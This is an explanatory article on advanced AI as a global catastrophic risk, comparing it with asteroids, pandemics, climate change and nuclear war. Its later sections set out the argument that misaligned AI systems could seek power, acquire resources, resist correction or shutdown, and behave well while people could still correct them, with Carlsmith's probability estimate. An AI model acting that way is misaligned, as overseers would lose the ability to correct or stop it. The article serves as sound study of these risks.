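# Artificial intelligence as a global catastrophic risk

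## What is a global catastrophic risk, and how did AI come to be called one?

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious damage to human well-being across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The worst of these risks, which researchers call existential risks, could cause human extinction or damage from which humanity could never recover. Since the early 2000s, a growing number of researchers have counted advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a global catastrophic risk. In 2023 the heads of several companies that build it publicly agreed, though many people doubt that it is one.

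The definition is deliberately loose. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic wanted one term to cover everything from volcanic eruptions to worldwide tyranny and economic collapse, and they admitted that such a mixture might not look like a subject at all. They defended it partly on practical grounds, arguing that money and attention are scarce, so somebody has to compare the dangers. The dangers also share mechanisms. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and fine particles and disturb the climate, and in many kinds of disaster much of the harm comes afterwards, as social order breaks down.

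### Scope and severity

In 2002 Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, had described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. He drew the first two as a grid of six boxes. The 2008 volume has a bigger grid, with a column for harms too small to notice and a row for harms that reach every future generation. Most of its boxes hold homely examples:

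| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Losing one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming of 0.001 °C | The 1918 influenza pandemic | Ageing (the editors add a question mark) |

The remaining row is for trans-generational harms. Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes where the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are in the most extreme box, trans-generational and terminal. "Endurable" means only that humanity as a whole could recover, so it includes an influenza that killed tens of millions of people. Bostrom put a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade in the same category, and added that neither would be acceptable.

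Probability here means the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare this to a cave that may have a lion in it. Staying out can be sensible even if the cave turns out to be empty. They also include risks that will arise only if people develop certain technologies, and in 2008 they gave AI as an example.

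Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a shorter definition of the worst category than Bostrom does. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would do that, as would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's clarification that, by "humanity", he did not intend to leave out animals, the environment or whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*.

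The exact definition of an existential catastrophe remains unsettled. Suppose a totalitarian government takes over the world, oppresses everyone for a long time and then falls. Under Bostrom's definition this was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent, but people living through the takeover could not have known that. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed counting any event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability (described in Beard and Torres, 2024, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*). Under that definition, the takeover could count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happened. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the choice between judging by what eventually happens and judging by prospects at the time, and considers the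 concept still not completely clear. For most purposes, it is enough to define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### Where the bar sits

In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic left the threshold for a global catastrophe vague but placed it between two markers. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small. A pandemic that killed 10 million people, or an event that cost $10 trillion, would be large enough even if some region of the world escaped. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated the upper marker as the definition, and others have often done the same. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that reports on these risks, sets the threshold at about a tenth of humanity, which is now more than 800 million people, or some eighty times the 10 million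 in the 2008 marker. A more recent scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, still finds no single precise definition.

Whether the 1918 influenza counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. It killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the people then alive, so it plainly qualifies if the threshold is one million or ten million deaths, but not if it is 10% of humanity. It came nowhere near causing human extinction.

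The choice of threshold also changes how common such events look. Bostrom and Cirkovic list more than a dozen historical disasters that they estimate killed over 10 million people, among them the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and both world wars. Almost no disasters have killed 10% of humanity, and none has caused human extinction. So when two people give very different odds of a "global catastrophe", it is worth checking first whether they mean the same thing. Statutes on AI use their own thresholds, which can be far lower.

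### Natural and human-made risks

Researchers usually sort the candidate risks by origin. The natural ones are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and pandemics of naturally occurring diseases. The human-made ones are nuclear war, pandemics of engineered pathogens, climate change and AI. The 2008 volume divides the human-made risks into unintended consequences, which include AI and climate change, and hostile acts, which include nuclear war and biotechnology. AI could fit either category, since people can misuse it deliberately and it can also cause harm that nobody intended.

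The volume acknowledges that none of these lines is sharp. Starvation used to follow mainly from drought or a shortage of prey, but modern famines tend to follow from wars, market failures and social breakdown. Conversely, the number of people a nuclear bomb kills depends a good deal on wind and rain.

Pandemics are the hardest risk to classify as natural or human-made. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord says he does not class even "natural" pandemics as natural risks, because human activity may make new outbreaks more likely and a connected world spreads them further than before. The distinction matters to him because *Homo sapiens* has survived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for about 2,000 centuries, which is evidence that such dangers are small in any one century. No comparable record exists for dangers that people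 created recently or are still changing. Ord notes that this does not show that human-made risks are large, only that we lack this reason to think they are small.

### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is the thing that directly does the damage, such as a pathogen or a nuclear exchange. It is only part of what makes a risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

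Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in a society that allows a hazard to cause harm, and exposure is the contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the earthquake is the hazard, buildings that fall down are the vulnerability, and a location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. If any of the three is removed, little risk remains. Bostrom and Cirkovic make a similar point, that earthquakes would hardly matter if everybody lived in tents. Liu and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable, which sturdier institutions would not help with.

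A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without directly causing them. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Its entry *Existential risk factor* applies the term only to existential risk and credits this narrower definition to Ord. It calls the opposite, a condition that makes existential catastrophe less likely, a security factor. Hostility between great powers is a typical risk factor. It may not kill anyone directly, but it raises the chance of nuclear war and makes it harder for governments to cooperate against a pandemic.

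AI can be either a hazard or a risk factor. A system that itself attacked people would be a hazard. Liu and colleagues also describe a case in which AI surveillance reveals where a country has hidden its nuclear weapons, which could upset the balance that deters either side from striking. If war followed, the nuclear exchange would be the hazard and AI a risk factor.

### The AI vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by programmers. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs on example data are close to what the programmers want. The model behind a chatbot, for instance, learns from enormous quantities of text. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It breaks a task into steps and uses tools such as a web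 browser or a programming environment to complete them, often with little human help.

Malicious use means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, so the system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. A "goal" here is the result that the system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings or wishes. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Misalignment can occur without loss of control, for example, when a program pursues the wrong goal but its operators notice and switch it off.

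Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine is misaligned, though nobody in the example wants to do harm, and people cannot stop it because it is so much more intelligent than they are.

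### How AI joined the list

The idea of human extinction is fairly recent. Beard and Torres point out that naturalists largely rejected the possibility that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed, around the beginning of the nineteenth century, that fossil bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished mammoths and mastodons. Scientists began to worry that humans could cause their own extinction after nuclear weapons appeared, and for decades they focused mainly on those weapons and the environment. Catastrophes caused by machines had been discussed much earlier, but only at the margins of the literature. The first mention of one caused by autonomous machines that Beard and Torres found is in "Darwin Amongst the Machines", an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler.

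The idea took its modern form in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published an article on what he called an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and so would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to let them keep it under control.

Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk as a research field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction by how probable he thought them, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and just ahead of engineered pathogens. The ranking was one philosopher's guess, offered as a basis for discussion, but it shows that AI was on the list from the field's first years,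 well before today's chatbots.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had founded an institute to study the problem, wrote the 2008 volume's chapter on AI, one of 22. The subject was still marginal. In his review, Baum called AI and nanotechnology "exotic" risks that lacked strong institutional research support, but he was glad the editors had included them. Martin Rees, the cosmologist who wrote the foreword, repeated Good's phrase about the last invention and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar".

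Institutional support came over the next decade, much of it from the effective altruism movement. Beard and Torres write that the movement helped to open the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Centre for Human Compatible AI in 2016. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a book-length treatment to a risk he had covered in one paragraph in 2002, and it was widely read outside universities. The order of concern had also shifted by 2020, when Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that biotechnology and advanced AI might pose much greater risk in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change, the dangers that had first made people aware that humanity could destroy itself.

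On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because they wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared that concern. The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so signing it shows little more than agreement that the risk should be a priority.

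The statement drew attention because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The chief executives of three leading AI developers signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities. Some signatories had worked on the older risks, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The leaders of Meta, another large AI developer, had not signed.

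## How large are the other risks, and how do we know?

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to estimate the other global catastrophic risks. They use frequency records to count how often something has happened, such as the number of large craters of a given age. They use physical models to calculate what an event would do, such as how far soot would cool the climate. Where they have neither, they rely on expert judgement. Most risks need a mixture, because the chance of an event and the number of people it would kill are separate questions, and the evidence on the first is often much better.

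In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six of these risks, including AI. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), of the research organisation RAND, published the result as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It is a useful baseline because it rates the evidence for each risk as well as the risk itself.

### Asteroids

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across, and roughly three-quarters of known species died out. An impact that size would kill mostly by throwing dust and sulphur compounds into the air, which would dim the sun. Plants would stop growing, and animals would starve. The details are still disputed, and Physics World's *'Lid' of asteroid dust smothered and burned the dinosaurs, say scientists* (2026) reports research suggesting that heat and fire may have caused the extinction.

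Craters and telescope observations show how often objects from space hit Earth. Willis and colleagues estimate that one about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits every 100 years or so. One 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years, and one 3 kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits about every 10 million years.

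Astronomers can also improve on these averages by finding individual asteroids and calculating their paths. In 1998 they knew of about 200 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, roughly 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with an estimated 50 left to find. None of those found is a current threat, according to Spacewatch, an asteroid survey in Arizona.

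*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a rate of one impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. If only the undiscovered 5% of these asteroids could now hit us without warning, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 100,000, ignoring comets. Ord's figure for the coming century is 1 in 120,000.

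Smaller asteroids are less completely catalogued. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than about 140 metres by 2020 (NASA Office of Inspector General). By August 2025 astronomers had found 11,373, and an estimated 14,000 remained undiscovered. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) calculate that an impact of this size is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. Such an impact is preventable, given enough warning. In 2022 a NASA mission changed an asteroid's orbit.

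The death toll is much less certain than the frequency. Some researchers think the impact of a one-kilometre asteroid would fall short of a global catastrophe. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, argues for caution because nobody has robust data, and he would start worrying at a diameter of 100 metres. A small impact could become a global disaster if, for example, a government mistook it for a nuclear attack.

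### Supervolcanoes

A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The global danger comes from particles that reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and block sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests would fail.

Geologists estimate the rate of supereruptions from old volcanic deposits, and the record has gaps. Willis and colleagues put the rate at about one every 15,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates, one every 17,000 years and one every 1.1 million years, which differ by a factor of about 65.

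Supereruptions probably do not threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out our species. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Floods of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years could more plausibly cause extinction. They probably played a part in three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

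A much smaller eruption could cause a catastrophe short of extinction. Eruptions one step down the scale, the size of Tambora's in 1815, recur within a few hundred years on average, according to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that even moderate eruptions could have catastrophic knock-on effects because so much critical infrastructure is now close to volcanoes. We have no credible way to prevent eruptions, unlike asteroid impacts.

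### Natural pandemics

Estimates of how often severe pandemics occur can draw on a record of human deaths, though even deaths are hard to count. Estimates of the toll from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million. An earlier case was worse. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that new diseases carried to the Americas by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population.

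To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could do that by itself. A natural disease could still contribute to an extinction that had other causes.

Historical frequency is a weaker guide to pandemic risk than to asteroid risk because people keep changing the conditions that affect pandemics. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, while scientific progress may make each one less severe.

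### A ceiling on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate what humanity's 200,000 years of survival imply about the risk from all natural dangers together, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and diseases would miss those.

Suppose that the risk of natural extinction is a constant p per century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving 2,000 in a row is:

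(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰

If p is 0.1%, this comes to about 13.5%. Our survival would then be lucky, but not remarkably so. If p is 0.3%, it drops to 0.25%, and if p is 1%, to about two in a billion. So a natural extinction risk of 1% per century is almost impossible to reconcile with the fact that we are here. (Note that 0.25% is the chance of surviving this long *if* the risk is 0.3%. It is not the chance that the risk is 0.3%.)

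The published version assumes a constant annual extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and compares each possible rate with a negligible one. Ruling out rates that make our survival less than a tenth as likely gives a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 1 in 870 per century. Ruling out only those that make it less than a millionth as likely gives a ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year, which the paper treats as nearly certain. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first ceiling to 1 in 870,000 per year. These ceilings are consistent with the fossil record, in which other human species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years.

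Past frequencies may understate the risk of extinction, an objection that *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops. Anyone who studies the history of their own species will find that it has not died out, whether the risk was low or their ancestors were lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that species that survived by luck should see a short record. Suppose that species like ours typically die out within 1,000 years but typically need a million years to develop science. A few would still develop science, but almost all of those would have done so unusually early, before they went extinct. They would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not the 200,000 that humans have. In the paper's simplest model, correcting for this bias never changes the ceiling by more than a factor of two.

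The reply fails if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record of survival, however high the risk. The authors find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing could have been quite different. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas goes further and argues that there is no such bias.

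More importantly, the ceiling applies only to extinction. Foragers could live through disasters that would wreck a society dependent on electricity and trade. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2023) concludes that deep human history tells us little about today's risk of a natural global catastrophe. Civilisation of any kind is only about 100 centuries old. With a 2% risk of worldwide collapse per century, it would still have had a 13% chance of lasting this long, so its survival does not rule out a risk of that size.

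The ceiling also doesn't apply to new technologies, because our ancestors never faced them. Our record of surviving these technologies is far too short to set a useful ceiling for them. If nuclear weapons had carried a 50% risk of extinction per century since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 57% chance of reaching 2026.

### Extreme climate change

Climate change would kill through heat, drought, floods, famine and disease. Warming this fast has no precedent in a world of billions of people, so the estimates come mainly from physical models rather than past frequencies. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C of warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles.

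Willis and colleagues consider 2 °C of warming likely, and think it would be catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They put the probability of more than 4 °C, which could be globally catastrophic, below 1%. Earlier estimates of extreme warming were much more alarming. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still cited a rough suggestion from ten years earlier of a 1% chance of 20 °C.

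Climate models are least reliable for the most extreme warming, which would do the most harm. Thawing permafrost might release methane and add to the warming. *Extinction of the human species* describes a model in which low clouds break up once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding another 8 °C of warming. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". Both could be right, but a low estimate is less reliable if few people have studied the worst cases.

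### Nuclear war

Blast, heat and radiation cause the immediate deaths in a nuclear war. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that explosions would kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout. Famine and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

The famine would result from nuclear winter. Explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send up soot. Most soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out with the rain, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can absorb sunlight for years, cooling the ground below. Crops then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

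In the best-known estimate of deaths from nuclear war, a 2022 study cited in *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues found that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Newer work adds damage to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) draws on simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot from the smaller war and 150 million tonnes from the larger. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports a modelling result that the smaller war could damage the ozone layer as much as the larger one.

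Critics of nuclear winter predictions mostly question the soot estimates. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the effects on climate would be milder. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that since the 1980s, university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture has shaped their judgement, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real. Even if he is right about this influence, it does not settle how high the smoke would rise.

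The most thorough review of the dispute is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee ran no models of its own. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how wars would unfold, how modern cities would burn and how societies would respond. It also found that the uncertainties compound from one step to the next. The committee criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than now exist; its largest scenario has 2,000. According to Toon, nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

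So the famine figures are best read as conditional. Billions could starve if that much soot gets that high. The figures could also be too low for smaller wars, since crop models do not capture every system that might fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and trade far from any explosion. But Ó hÉigeartaigh considers extinction unlikely as a direct result of nuclear war.

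Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war happens at all depend even more on judgement. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so analysts look at near misses and have to guess how near they were. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites published estimates for an accidental nuclear war of 1% per year and of 0.3% to 3%. If they stayed constant for a century, these rates would give anything from a 26% to a 95% chance of war. Willis and colleagues found estimates for this century from negligible to over 80%. The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 counts somewhat against the higher estimates, because at 3% per year the chance of getting this far without one was only about 10%.

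### Engineered pandemics

Natural diseases face limits that a designed one might not. Somebody could in principle build a pathogen that spreads easily, kills most of the people it infects and causes no symptoms until it has reached much of the world. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. They thought such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

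There are very few cases to learn from. Several states have run large biological weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone except its own members, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out local attacks with nerve agents. None of these programmes or attacks came close to causing a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues find little evidence for assessing the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.

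Experts therefore disagree a good deal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low but did not rule it out, while Ord puts the existential risk from such pathogens at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Some of that gap exists because Ord also counts a collapse with no recovery, but much of it is disagreement about the risk itself.

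### The evidence side by side

The evidence on AI risk resembles the evidence on engineered pandemics more than the evidence on asteroids. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling behind any estimate. The table runs from the risks with the best frequency records to those whose estimates depend almost entirely on judgement.

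| Risk | Frequency record | Physical model | Left to expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters, and a nearly complete count of the largest bodies | Very good for orbits, weaker for effects on climate | How many people would die |
| Supervolcanoes | Old deposits, with gaps | Fair for regional effects, weaker for global ones | Whether food supplies would hold up |
| Natural pandemics | Centuries of outbreaks, under changing conditions | Useful once the disease is known | How bad the next one could be |
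| Extreme climate change | None for warming this fast in a modern society | Good for the next few decades, weaker for tipping points | Whether societies could cope |
| Nuclear war | Two bombings in 1945, and near misses | Good for blast and for cooling from a given amount of soot, poor for fires | The chance of war, and how people would respond |
| Engineered pandemics | A few attempts, no global event | Little | Nearly everything |
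| AI | No global catastrophe | Little | Nearly everything, including how the harm would come about |

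## What is the argument that advanced AI belongs on the list?

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and nobody has a good model of how it would, so the case for putting it on the list rests mainly on an argument. Versions differ, but most run roughly like this:

1. Humans have power over other species because of their intelligence.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
3. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such machines.
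4. The machines' goals may differ from ours.
5. A capable system with different goals has reason to gain resources and resist correction.
6. People might fail to stop it.

If all six hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. The argument covers only misalignment. Malicious use could also kill a great many people, and it doesn't require machines with goals of their own.

### The case for each premise

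The best-known detailed version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He points out that no other species could build Tokyo or the Large Hadron Collider. He attributes this human power to abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, together with inherited culture and technology.

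People often illustrate the point with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because we are cleverer, not because we are stronger. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled them, and an untaught human alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. So some of our power comes from accumulated culture, which a clever machine would not automatically have. (A machine trained on a large share of human writing would start with a good deal of it, though.)

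The main reason to think machines can surpass us is that the brain has tight physical limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second. The brain uses about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences make it unlikely that human brains are close to the maximum possible intelligence, though speed and size are not the same as intelligence.

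Companies have clear incentives to build AI systems that can plan and act towards a goal. Such systems are useful for many kinds of work, and a company that refuses to build one may lose business to a company that does. These incentives can apply even to a product with a defect nobody wants. In Carlsmith's example, if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make them.

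The machines' goals may differ from ours because developers do not write those goals directly. They train a system until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they may not understand what its goals are.

The fifth premise does the most to set AI apart from other dangerous technologies. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The reasoning applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead, which excludes a program that aims only to finish the next sentence.

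The hardest premise to judge is that people would fail to stop such a system. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, some of which would provoke recalls, laws or even international bans. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and most scientists have avoided human cloning. But warnings aren't always enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. There might also be little warning, because a capable system might behave well while people could still correct it.

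### Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume, is an early statement of much of this argument. When he drafted it in 2006, he could find no major earlier work on the subject to cite. He wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

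People misunderstand AI partly because they tend to imagine it as a kind of person. They evolved to predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place, and they do the same with things that aren't human. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would share human ideas of attractiveness. Yudkowsky also cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. People still tended to think of it as having human limits.

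This warning applies to pessimists as well as optimists. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in the claim that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. Anyone making that claim must still explain why the AI would aim to do so.

Yudkowsky then asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. Human minds fill a tiny circle in one corner, and two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. On this view, nobody can say what AIs in general will want, because that depends on which one somebody builds. The engineer's job is to choose a design whose effects will be good. Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict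 where they will end up. Similarly, people might be unable to follow the reasoning of a very intelligent machine, so they would need to be confident about the outcome it would produce.

Yudkowsky argued that AI could cause a catastrophe if its builders wrongly believed they had made it friendly. Civil engineers can say that a bridge will hold 30 tonnes because they chose a design they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead resemble alchemists, who expected a series of chemical steps to produce gold without knowing why it should. The researchers would assemble pieces that worked and assume that the result would be friendly. He wrote that not knowing how to make an AI friendly isn't deadly if the builders know that they don't know. He distinguished technical failure, in which a system doesn't do what its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which the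 builders aim at the wrong thing and achieve it.

The last part of Yudkowsky's case is self-improvement, Good's idea that an intelligent machine could design better ones. People learn and invent, but they have never redesigned the human brain, which is much the same as it was 10,000 years ago. He compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, even at 0.9994, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. He let it run for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

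An AI could likewise improve itself slowly for years, while each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement, and then speed up abruptly. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, though he admitted he had no precise theory for calculating this.

Some parts of the chapter have held up better than others. Yudkowsky compared early researchers' hopes for neural networks to alchemy, but neural networks made today's AI possible. Their success also makes his warning about builders who don't understand what they have built more relevant. His account of the space of all possible minds applies less well to today's language models, which learn from human writing and so are hardly random picks from that space. This may make their behaviour more familiar, but it doesn't show that their goals match ours.

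### Carlsmith's estimate

Unlike Yudkowsky, Carlsmith put a number on the risk, by breaking the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070. The claims concern what are called "advanced planning systems" here. These systems make and carry out plans, have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.

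Each probability in the table assumes that all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
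| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the estimate is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each claim, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

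The largest doubts are about whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether the damage would keep growing. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that the damage would grow from one to the other, because a world that had let it reach a trillion dollars would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

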